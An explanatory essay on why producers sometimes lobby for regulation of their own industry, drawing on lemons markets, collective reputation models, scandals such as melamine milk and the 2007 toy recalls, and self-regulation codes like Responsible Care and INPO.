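# Why producers sometimes demand regulation of their own industry

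## What it means for an industry to ask for rules on itself

Businesses usually resist regulation of their own trade, but sometimes an industry asks a government to bind it by law. In the late 1980s, for example, the organic food industry in the United States petitioned Congress for a federal standard, and in 1990 Congress passed a law requiring one. Makers of butter, wine and processed food made similar requests at other times, and by late 2026 several of the companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems were also asking for binding rules. Economists have two main explanations. One is that honest producers need a law because buyers cannot tell them from careless ones. The other is that producers use the law to keep competitors out and prices up.

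The organic industry's request for regulation looks odd from the point of view of a single firm. According to Rawson (2006), in *Organic Agriculture in the United States*, the industry went to Congress after failing to agree on its own production and certification standards. The resulting law required growers to file a plan with a certifying agent, keep records for five years, and keep prohibited substances off their land for three years before selling a crop as organic. Lynch's *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards* put the industry's fees at about $19 million a year, or some 1.5 percent of its 1989 sales of $1.25 billion. Yet a farmer needed no law to grow carrots without synthetic pesticides, and could have kept to a stricter standard than any Congress might choose. But the farmer could not stop a neighbour from selling ordinary carrots as organic. Why one producer cares so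 much about what another sells depends largely on what buyers are able to find out.

### What buyers can and cannot find out

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Clothes are a "search good" because a shopper can judge them by looking at them in the shop. Wine is an "experience good" because the buyer learns its quality only by using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) credits this classification to Phillip Nelson's work of 1970. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the "credence good", whose quality the buyer cannot check even after using it. Their typical example, Dulleck and Kerschbamer note, was repair work, since a car's owner cannot tell whether the garage replaced a part that was sound. Organic food is also a credence good, because an organic carrot differs from an ordinary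 one in how the farmer grew it, which the buyer cannot learn by looking at the carrot or eating it.

Traceability is whether a buyer can find out who made an item, which is separate from whether the buyer can check its quality. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, contrast a Bic pen with a French brie. Both are experience goods, but someone with a bad pen knows to avoid Bic, while someone with a bad brie rarely knows which farm it came from and can only think less of brie in general. The cheesemakers therefore share a collective reputation, the quality buyers expect from a whole group when they cannot tell its members apart. A garage sells a credence good, but its customers know which garage did the work. The grower of a loose organic carrot is in a weaker position, since the shopper can neither check the carrot nor name the farm.

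Governments have two common remedies. A minimum quality standard forbids selling below a stated level of quality or safety. For example, nobody may practise medicine without a licence, however low the fee. A quality mark leaves lower-quality goods on sale and reserves a label for producers who meet a stated standard. The US Department of Agriculture's "USDA Organic" seal is a quality mark, open only to products that are at least 95 percent organic. The department uses both remedies for other foods. McQuade and colleagues reported that in 2009 it graded nearly all fruits and vegetables for any grower willing to pay, and enforced compulsory standards in 26 industries. The organic law has elements of both, because a farmer may still sell an ordinary carrot but commits an offence by calling it organic.

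### How bad goods drive out good ones

Hidden quality harms honest sellers as well as buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, is the classic demonstration. The owner of a used car knows how good it is but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and owners of fairly good cars withdraw as well.

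In Akerlof's example, this stops all trade. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, since each is worth more to the buyer than to the owner. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because at any price *p* the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

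Akerlof chose cars because they were easy to picture and did not claim the example was realistic; people do sell used cars. The example also treats each car's quality as fixed, whereas farmers and manufacturers decide how carefully to work. Akerlof addressed that choice too, in a point that applies directly to producers who ask for rules. Where buyers judge by an average, "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group" and not to the seller who provided it, so each seller has a reason to cut corners. The harm from dishonest trade therefore includes both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

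Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains of hotels and restaurants, and licences as the market's own defences. A guarantee or a brand helps only if the buyer knows whom to go back to, so a pen maker can manage without a law more easily than a carrot grower. Akerlof thought government intervention might in some cases leave all parties better off, including sellers, but he warned that bodies set up to vouch for quality could gather power "with ill consequences of their own". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, judged his article probably the single most important contribution to the economics of information.

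### Leland: a standard can help, if someone else sets it

Hayne Leland analyzed minimum standards as a remedy in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Suppose that better doctors could also earn more in some other job. Patients cannot tell doctors apart, so all doctors charge the same fee, which reflects average skill, and the best doctors leave. Each good doctor who stays raises the average and therefore every other doctor's fee, but collects only the common fee, so too few good doctors stay. A minimum standard removes the worst doctors, which raises the average and the fee, and some of the better doctors come back.

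Akerlof's car example can illustrate the effect with numbers, although Akerlof did not work out this case. Suppose a law bans the sale of cars with quality below 2/3, the worst third, and buyers have enough money to bid the price up to what the cars are worth to them. At a price of 2, every owner of a permitted car will sell, and buyers will pay that price because the average car on sale has quality 4/3 and is worth 2 to them. Two thirds of all cars now sell, where none did before, and traders get nearly nine tenths of the gain they would have if buyers could see quality. The owners of the banned cars lose nothing, since they could not sell before either.

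Problems arise when the sellers choose the standard. Raising it from two thirds to 1.5 lifts the price from 2 to about 2.6, which benefits the owners who still qualify. But only a quarter of the cars now qualify, and the total gain from trade falls by about half. Every owner of a better car would like the standard set exactly at the quality of that car. Leland concluded that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Members of the profession gain from a higher fee and have no reason to consider what patients lose by paying it or by going without.

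American officials have raised the same worry about fruit. McQuade and colleagues recount that when a federal marketing board proposed minimum quality standards for Michigan tart cherries, the Department of Justice objected that the board could limit supply by tightening the standards in years of heavy crops.

Leland's case for standards has limits. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard does the most good in his model when buyers care a great deal about quality, when they do not cut their purchases much as the price rises, and when quality is cheap to provide. Medicine meets the first two conditions but not the third. The blog also argues that certification, which informs buyers without banning anybody, would probably serve everyone better where it is workable. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality tends to produce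 a lemons market but denied that this alone justifies a standard. Leland's result depends on the best sellers having the best alternatives outside the trade. If they have the worst, say because their skill is useless elsewhere, a low price drives out the bad sellers first, and a licence may do harm.

### Stigler: regulation as something an industry acquires

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, and the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people, which no firm can do. An industry may seek four things from that power: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Money is the least useful, because new rivals will enter to share it. Stigler therefore hypothesized that every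 industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The public puts up with the result because each voter loses too little to bother finding out about it, while the industry gains enough to pay for votes and campaigns.

Stigler's best example is the weight limits that states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. This is good evidence that industries use the law against each other, but weaker evidence about industries that ask for rules on themselves, since the railways were asking for limits on trucks.

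Occupational licensing comes closer. Stigler tested whether states licensed 11 occupations earlier where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities, both of which should give it more political influence. More than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust. Incomes have historically risen after licensing, but that doesn't help much either. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, point out that incomes would rise if a licence shut out competitors, but also if it made customers more willing to trust the trade.

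Economists now use "regulatory capture" to mean control of a regulator or its rules by the firms it is meant to regulate. Stigler's article is the standard reference for the idea, although the phrase appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and its main example is the line about industries acquiring regulation. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version defended by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do real good for health or safety and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and established companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. If Peltzman is right, a rule's public benefits do not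 show why the industry wanted it, and the public may not have been cheated even if the rule hurts small competitors.

### Five motives

Leland and Stigler between them leave room for several reasons why a producer might ask for binding rules. Five are worth keeping apart:

1. The producer may want to protect a reputation that it shares with careless rivals. When buyers cannot trace a bad item they blame the whole group, so a law that stops the careless also protects the careful.
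2. It may want to raise its rivals' costs, by supporting a rule that burdens them more than itself. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, cites the thirteenth-century English cloth standard that happened to match the looms of London weavers and no others.
3. It may want one rule in place of many. By 1991, 22 American states had organic laws or regulations, and the differences among them forced farmers and processors to produce and label differently for sale across state lines.
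4. It may want to head off something harsher. In nineteenth-century Germany one group of credit cooperatives campaigned for compulsory audits, but its leader wanted the cooperatives' own associations to carry them out, partly for fear that the state would otherwise seize the cooperatives' property.
5. It may accept a cost only on condition that its competitors are bound to pay it as well. A producer with this motive may sincerely favour the higher standard and still refuse to adopt it alone.

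One request can easily serve several of these at once. In *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*, Leahy (2010) recalled that Vermont farmers had asked for the organic law. They told him they were willing to meet higher standards but wanted a national one so that they could "compete on a level playing field". They plainly wanted the rules to bind their competitors too, but they also stood to gain from a label that shoppers would trust and from a single rule across the states. We can't infer their motive from the phrase they used, because producers seeking an unfair advantage also talk of levelling the field, as Yandle warns.

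## How one producer's bad goods cost the others

When buyers cannot trace a bad item, the careless producer bears only a small part of the loss and the others bear the rest. Leland took each doctor's skill as given and asked who would stay in the trade. McQuade and colleagues instead let firms choose the quality of their products, and worked out how much quality firms supply when they share one reputation and how a legal minimum affects their profits.

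### Ten firms with one name

Suppose *n* identical firms sell a good that buyers cannot trace to its maker. Every unit sells at the same price *P*, which decreases with total output *Q* and increases with the collective reputation *R*, the average quality of all units on sale. Each firm chooses its output and its quality, *k*. A unit of quality *k* costs *c*(*k*) to make, and each step up in quality costs more than the one before.

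A firm that makes a small improvement pays the extra cost, *c*′(*k*), on every unit it makes. If buyers could see whose product had improved, they would pay that firm *P*₂ more, where *P*₂ is the rise in price per unit of reputation. But they know only the average, which rises by 1/*n* when one of *n* equal firms improves by one unit. The firm therefore collects only *P*₂/*n* more on each unit it sells, and its competitors collect the same without spending anything. It stops improving where *P*₂/*n* = *c*′(*k*), whereas a firm with the whole market to itself would continue until *P*₂ = *c*′(*k*). The shortfall comes from sharing the name, and it grows with the number of firms that share it.

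Suppose ten firms sell at a price of 20 + 4*R* − *Q*, where *R* is their shared reputation and *Q* their total output, and each good costs *k*²/2 to make at quality *k*. Buyers pay 4 more for each unit of reputation, but a firm that raises its own quality by one unit raises the price by only 0.4. Another unit of quality adds *k* to the cost of each good, so all ten firms settle at a quality of 0.4. Each makes about 2 goods, sells them at a price of about 2 and earns a profit of 3.8. No firm gains by improving alone. If one raised its quality to 4 while the others stayed at 0.4, each good would cost it 8 to make and the price would rise to only about 3.5.

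Suppose instead that a law forbids selling goods below a quality of 4. Every firm now spends 8 a unit, but reputation also rises to 4 and the price rises to about 10.5. Each firm's profit rises to 6.5. Buyers pay five times as much as before for goods that are ten times as good, and they buy more of them. The table shows the results for other minimum qualities. "Buyers' gain" is the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay.

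| Minimum quality | Unit cost | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (firms choose 0.4) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 191 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 279 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 324 |
| 6 | 18 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 279 |
| 8 | 32 | 33.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 165 |

This example uses straight-line demand for simplicity, whereas McQuade and colleagues assume that the price falls faster and faster as output grows, and that each further gain in reputation raises the price by less. Their general result follows the same pattern as the table, provided that the value buyers put on quality does not depend on how much is on sale. Tightening the standard raises output and total welfare until another step in quality costs as much as it is worth to buyers, which happens here at 4. Beyond 4, both fall, and at 8 firms and buyers are worse off than with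 no law.

Firms and buyers in the table prefer the same standard, whereas Leland expected a profession to set its own standard too high. Leland's doctors gain when a stricter rule shuts out other doctors, but the firms here are identical, so a rule shuts out none of them. Real producers differ, and those who can reach a high quality cheaply would have Leland's reason to ask for too high a standard as well as the reason in this example for wanting one.

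The example also depends on buyers caring about quality. If they did not, and the price were simply 20 − *Q*, a standard of 4 would cut each firm's profit from 3.3 to 1.2, and no firm would ask for one. But McQuade and colleagues point out that this result depends on the shape of demand. In some markets, a rule that raises every firm's costs reduces output and raises the price so much that every firm earns more, even though buyers get nothing they value. The Department of Justice had a similar concern when it objected to the cherry standards. So an industry's support for a standard does not prove that the standard protects a reputation.

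### Buyers who know only the country

Buyers who cannot identify a firm may still know which country its goods came from, so each country has its own reputation. A country with fewer exporters tends to sell better goods, because each exporter shares that reputation with fewer others. If the ten firms in the example are divided equally between two countries, quality doubles to 0.8 and profit per firm rises from 3.8 to about 4.3, although no government has set a standard.

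If one of the two countries then requires a quality of 2 from its exporters, each exporter's profit rises from 4.3 to about 14.3. Firms in the other country make the same goods as before, but each firm's profit falls to about 0.4. Buyers now get better value from the regulated country and its firms expand, so the unregulated firms have to cut their price from 2.4 to about 1 to sell anything. Buyers gain whichever country they buy from. McQuade and colleagues prove that the gains and losses go in these directions whenever the standard is not excessive. The sizes of the changes are specific to this example, which has only two countries and a very simple model of demand.

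The advantage is also temporary if the other country can copy the rule. Once both countries require a quality of 2, every firm in the example earns 5.6, which is far less than the first country's firms earned when only they were regulated but more than any firm earned before either country had the rule. The result also requires that exporters cannot put another country's name on their goods, since unregulated firms would have a strong incentive to do so. Within those limits, exporters have reason to ask their own government for a strict standard because it improves their shared reputation and takes customers from foreign competitors without regulating them.

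### How a good name runs down

In the example, buyers always know the current average quality, so a fall in quality lowers the price at once, but real buyers find out late. Winfree and McCluskey's *Collective Reputation and Quality* adds this delay to an earlier model in which reputation moves gradually towards the quality firms are currently selling. A firm can then sell poor goods for a while at the price that earlier, better goods earned. Winfree and McCluskey call this "extracting" from the stock of reputation, and they analyze it with the mathematics economists use for fishing fleets, where each boat keeps its whole catch but the entire fleet shares the loss of breeding stock.

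In their model, reputation settles where *p*′(*R*) = (1 + *rN*/*γ*)*c*′(*q*). Here *p*′(*R*) is how much the price rises per unit of reputation, *c*′(*q*) is the cost of one more unit of quality, *N* is the number of firms, *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profit, and *γ* is the speed at which buyers learn. Quality falls as *N* grows, and more steeply when firms are impatient or buyers learn slowly. If prices and costs are as in the earlier example, the discount rate is 5 percent a year and the learning speed is 1, ten firms would settle at a quality of about 2.7 and a thousand firms at less than 0.1.

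Ten firms do much better here than the 0.4 in the earlier example because Winfree and McCluskey's formula assumes that each firm expects the others to match their quality to the current reputation. A firm that lets its quality slip then expects the rest to follow, which makes slipping more costly. If each firm expected the others to keep their quality the same, the ten would end up near 0.4 again. The formula therefore probably understates the problem in a trade whose members hardly notice one another, which may be true of growers of a common crop.

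Their example was Washington apples. The state's growers had a high reputation, but the grading system rewarded colour, shape and size and mostly ignored taste and texture. The "Washington Apple" sticker certified only where the fruit came from. An earlier study by McCluskey and two colleagues, using monthly prices from 1996 to 1999, had found that the reputation still raised the price but was declining. The decline fits the theory, but free riding may not have caused it, since tastes or competing fruit may also have changed.

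The dispute over old apples is more direct evidence of the growers' incentives. Apples lose acid and crispness after about nine months in storage, even in controlled air, and shoppers cannot see their age. The industry lobbied the state legislature for a law that generally prohibited selling the previous year's crop as fresh after October 1. Growers could still sell old fruit for juice or canning, but at a much lower price. One packing house, the Evans Fruit Company, sued the state to keep selling old apples as fresh, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and in September 2002 a county judge ruled in its favour.

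A group's damaged reputation may not recover when the careless producers leave. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) explains why, using corruption as its main case. In the model, people meet new trading partners in each period, and partners who trust them offer them more valuable work. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating now against the loss of trust later. Partners only sometimes discover that a person has cheated in the past, so they judge people partly by their own records and partly by how the group behaves.

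Suppose that cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period, and everyone who is open to it cheats. The extra profit then disappears, but those who cheated continue, because their past cheating may be discovered at any time and they have less to lose by cheating again. Trading partners cannot tell newcomers, who have never cheated, from old cheats who have not been caught, so they distrust both. Honesty therefore earns the newcomers little. In Tirole's phrase, they suffer from "the original sin of their elders", and they cheat too, so the distrust remains justified after the elders have gone.

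Tirole found that one period of tough enforcement, by contrast, did not restore trust, because partners' expectations changed only after a minimum number of periods without cheating. He showed this in an example and had no general proof. Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, add that the trap depends on the kind of news that reaches buyers. In Tirole's model only bad behaviour comes to light, so an honest newcomer has no way to stand out. Their model has a single outcome when critics, prizes or inspectors draw attention to good products, and nobody gets stuck. The trap is therefore more dangerous for makers of infant formula, who make the news when something goes wrong, than for winemakers, who can win medals.

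### What scandals cost firms that did nothing wrong

Economists can measure how much of a reputation producers share by looking at how a scandal affects firms whose own products have not changed. In 2008 milk and infant formula from several Chinese companies turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical, and infants died. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combines export records for each firm and product with government inspection reports that showed whose milk was contaminated. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84 percent relative to the trend in Chinese industry. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64 percent as large.

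Firms that inspectors had cleared did no better abroad than firms that nobody had inspected, so foreign buyers evidently put little weight on the Chinese government's word. New exporters lost more than established ones, as one would expect from Tirole's account of newcomers. A ban on a country's milk also applies to clean and dirty firms alike, so some of the loss may reflect decisions by importing governments more than by shoppers, though the harm to an honest exporter is the same either way.

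The American toy recalls of 2007 had a similar effect on domestic shoppers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued more than 200 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, and most of the toy recalls were for lead in goods made in China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) tracked monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007 and compared the Christmas seasons. Shops had already removed the recalled toys, so any change in sales reflected what buyers inferred about the toys that remained. At Christmas 2007, makers that had recalled nothing sold about 25 percent fewer toys than at Christmas 2005. Makers with a recall lost about a further 30 percent in the type of toy recalled.

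The 25 percent fall is harder to interpret than the additional 30 percent loss. Freedman and colleagues could estimate the additional loss by comparing affected types of toy with unaffected ones, but they could compare a fall across the whole industry only with earlier years, and Christmas 2007 might have been poor anyway. They note that video game sales rose by about 43 percent between 2006 and 2007 and that book sales were flat, so a general slump in spending is an unlikely explanation. Buyers also moved to more expensive toys, so the industry's revenue fell by only about 12 percent. Still, the industry was clearly worried enough about safety to accept rules it might once have fought, and Congress passed a new product safety law in 2008.

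Large toy makers lost a smaller share of their sales than companies that had done nothing wrong. Mattel, which recalled nearly a million toys on a single day in August, lost about 17 percent of its infant and preschool sales that Christmas, less than the typical loss of a maker without recalls. It sold many kinds of toy, and shoppers who avoided one kind bought others. A small company that made only toy trains had nothing else to sell when buyers stopped trusting trains. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large firms may also have spent money rebuilding their reputations, or that shoppers did not know that Mattel owned the Fisher-Price brand. They concluded that firms in an industry where one producer's bad goods hurt the others invest too little in safety and have a reason to support common standards.

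Milk and preschool toys are hard to trace to their producers, but every car buyer knows who made the car. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect on the other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. It compares their sales before and after the scandal with those of non-German makers, and combines this with a model of what car buyers would pay. Although buyers knew that it was Volkswagen that had cheated, the value they put on the other German cars fell by $2,057 on average. Annual sales of those cars were 34.6 percent lower than the estimates imply they would have been without the scandal, which doesn't necessarily mean that they fell by a third from the previous year.

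### When a scandal helps competitors

A scandal also sends customers to competitors, and sometimes this outweighs the harm it does them. In the toy recalls, some competitors gained sales and others lost them. In June and September 2007, RC2 recalled about 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and accessories. RC2's own sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5 percent at Christmas. Other companies licensed to make Thomas toys saw their sales of Thomas vehicles fall by 42.9 percent, about twice the 21 percent loss on unrelated toys from other makers.

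Mattel's August recall included figures of Dora the Explorer, another children's character. Mattel's sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53 percent, but other companies sold over 40 percent more Dora goods in a season when most toy sales were falling. Freedman and colleagues attribute the contrast to how similar the products were. Nearly all Thomas toys are trains, so a parent who remembered something about Thomas and lead would have struggled to tell which trains were safe. The other Dora products were things like umbrellas, a toy kitchen and electronic learning games, which a parent could buy without worrying about the painted figures. These comparisons cover too few product lines for a proper statistical test, but earlier research on car recalls is consistent with them. Freedman and colleagues report that, in that research, a recall reduced demand for similar-sized cars from other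 makers but did not reduce demand for the recalled maker's other cars.

Bai and colleagues also found smaller losses for innocent dairy firms in countries where people had better information about who was involved in the scandal. Publicity alone does not reduce the losses. Among the toy makers, recalls that attracted fewer than ten news stories had no detectable effect on sales, and the most heavily reported ones reduced sales most. News that a product is dangerous frightens people away from similar products unless they also learn which firms were responsible and can recognize the others.

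A competitor is therefore likely to gain when buyers can tell its product from the bad one and believe the fault is limited to the guilty firm. It is likely to lose if they suspect its product has the same fault, say because it buys from the same factories or uses the same technology. Other German carmakers lost even though their cars were easy to recognize, presumably because buyers suspected that the cheating had spread beyond Volkswagen. Producers who expect to gain from a competitor's disgrace have less reason to support a rule that would prevent it.

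### Names of one's own, and names worth sharing

The case for a legal standard is weaker where producers have well-known brands. Some large Washington packing houses, such as Stemilt Growers, put their own stickers on their apples. Stemilt therefore keeps more of the reward for growing good fruit and depends less on the quality of its neighbours' fruit. Smaller growers with no sticker can still cut costs and sell under the state's name. The companies that can best afford a strict rule may therefore need its protection least, although the Volkswagen case suggests that a famous brand does not remove the need entirely.

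A shared name can also improve quality, which the example of the ten firms leaves out. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, start from the premise that a very small producer may sell too little for buyers to learn about its quality. If nobody will remember whether its last cheese was good, the producer has little reason to make a good one. When several small producers sell under one name, buyers have more evidence to judge by, which gives each producer more reason to make good products. Each is still tempted to free ride, so the shared name improves quality only if the added incentive is stronger than that temptation.

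Their numerical example has forty firms, ten of which are capable of reliably good work. A capable firm makes a good product 95 percent of the time if it invests and 40 percent of the time if it does not. A good product is worth 1 to a buyer, and the investment costs 0.14. Buyers later pay more to firms, or groups of firms, whose earlier products were good. For a firm on its own, investing raises later revenue by only about 0.12, so it does not invest. When capable firms share a name, the gain from investing exceeds 0.14 in groups of two to five and is largest, at 0.19, in a group of three. In larger groups, a single bad product hardly changes what buyers think of the group, so firms free ride on the others' investment.

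Fishman and colleagues cite two findings in support. Research on Italian wine found that a shared name's reputation was better the more bottles it covered and worse the more producers it covered. In a laboratory experiment, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the individual seller's record, but average quality fell as the number of sellers grew. The theory depends, though, on each group's founder being able to tell capable firms from incapable ones and choose which to invite. Any grower in the state can use a name like "Washington apples", and there are far more than five growers.

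Fleckinger and colleagues find that when producers differ, total quality can be higher if they share a reputation than if each has its own. In their model, good products have some chance of being recognized, through a prize or a critic's review, and those that go unrecognized sell at a price that reflects the group's average quality. A producer with a high reputation gains little from recognition, because even its unrecognized products sell well, so it is tempted to put in less effort. Careless members lower the group's average, which makes recognition more valuable to the others. The members who can make good products cheaply then work harder to earn it.

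But such a group tends to fall apart. The producers with the lowest costs do better under their own names, so they leave, and then those with the next-lowest costs have the same reason to go. Fleckinger and colleagues show that the group can survive if it pays its members to stay, for example by charging all of them a fee and returning the money as a bonus on the price each one gets. Without such a payment, the group lasts only if producers who want to leave are required to stay.

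## Why producers ask for a law and not just a promise

A shared name can also lose its value if some producers stay in the group but stop doing what the others expect. The ten firms in the earlier example would all gain from a minimum quality of 4, and they may not need a government to get it. They could adopt a voluntary code, as chemical companies did in 1989 and AI labs have done more recently. A voluntary code is a standard that producers set for themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking it. If all ten firms kept to the code, each would earn a profit of 6.5, the same as under a law.

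### One cheat among ten

Suppose all ten firms promise quality 4, but one secretly sells quality 0. Its goods now cost nothing to make, instead of 8 each. Average quality falls only from 4 to 3.6, so if no firm changes its output, the price falls from about 10.5 to 8.9. The cheat's profit rises from 6.5 to about 22.8. The other nine still spend 8 on each good and now make less than 1 on it, so their profits fall to about 2.4 each, which is less than the 3.8 they earned before the promise.

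Keeping a promise that others break can therefore be worse than having no promise. Each firm is tempted to cheat whatever the others do, because dropping from 4 to 0 always saves it 8 a unit and lowers the price by 1.6. If a second firm cheats, the price falls to about 7.3 and the eight honest firms lose money on every unit they sell. They would presumably break the promise too, and all ten would be back where they started. A manager who foresees this may refuse to sign the code but gladly obey a law.

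If nine firms adopt the code and the tenth declines to join, the figures are the same as if it had joined and cheated, but it has broken no promise. A code therefore needs some power over outsiders who sell under the same name, as well as a way to detect and punish cheats. Cheating adds about 16.3 to a firm's profit in this example, so if the others catch only one cheat in four, the penalty must exceed 65, or ten times what an honest firm earns.

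### When a club can police itself

Some groups do manage without a law, and *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) explains when. In its model, each island has one seller. Customers buy an experience good twice, and between the two purchases some of them move to another island, where they know nothing about the seller. Only customers who stay and buy again reward a seller acting alone for good quality. Even if nobody moves, the seller's quality is half what it would be if buyers could see quality before buying, and it falls to the minimum if everybody moves.

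The sellers can do better by forming a club that sets a standard, inspects its members and expels any that fall short before trading starts. The members have a selfish reason to expel cheats. If they let a cheat stay, some of its disappointed customers will move to other islands, see the club's name on the local shop and expect bad quality there too. Each member weighs that lost business against the cost of inspection. The club works if inspection is cheap, customers move around a lot and there are few members, since each member's share of the damage shrinks as the club grows.

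Their formula gives a rough limit on what inspections can cost. In a club of ten where half the customers move, inspecting a member must cost less than 3.75 percent of the profit that member would earn if buyers could see quality. In a club of a hundred, the limit is under 0.4 percent. Both figures assume that inspections are always accurate and that customers hear of every expulsion before they buy, so real clubs have a harder task.

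Gehrig and Jost give the example of an association that Swiss regional banks founded in 1971, partly to strengthen public confidence in them. It set up no board to check its members because people already thought Swiss banks were safe. In 1991 one regional bank, the Spar- und Leihkasse Thun, failed and damaged the reputation of the rest. The association appointed examiners and began to expel members for bad conduct only after that failure.

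### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it. The code had no examiners, and in practice the association did not expel members.

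The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often restricts the penalties that rival firms may impose on one another.

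King and Lenox tested the code on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using records from 1987 to 1996. The code had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from a federal inventory of the toxic releases that plants must report. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business.

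Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, which fits the idea that they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business. Economists call this adverse selection, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main threats to a code. If a code cannot keep bad performers out, they have a reason to join and hide among the good ones.

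After the code took effect, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides weak evidence that the code made members worse and none that it made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and after 1990 non-members' reductions sped up while members' did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, and so looked dirtier than they were.

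Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, using records from 1988 to 2001 and methods designed to account for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class both studies among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, and cite others that found such programmes quite effective. The industry evidently decided that self-grading was not enough. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that in 2005 Responsible Care began to require every participant to obtain independent third-party certification.

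### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities had a similar scare in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives a short account of INPO and considers whether oil companies should copy it.

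INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site for two weeks every two years. Some were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from other utilities. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5, and once a year its president read out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

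*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to cut emergency shutdowns and to reduce the rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. This is harder to verify than the record of Responsible Care, because every utility joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. A government regulator was also inspecting the same plants over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO has not inspected some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. Still, plants changed their practices and executives lost their jobs because of INPO, and nobody has shown that Responsible Care had such an effect on its members in its early years.

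INPO's membership was much smaller, with 26 utilities and 66 sites in 2011. That was few enough for all the chief executives to meet in one room and for each to feel that another's accident could ruin them all, which matches Gehrig and Jost's prediction about small clubs. Inspection was also easier because the plants stayed in one place and used a few known designs. Government regulation had limited competition between utilities, so they had less to hide from one another's engineers. Oil companies, by contrast, worried that visiting inspectors would carry their methods to competitors.

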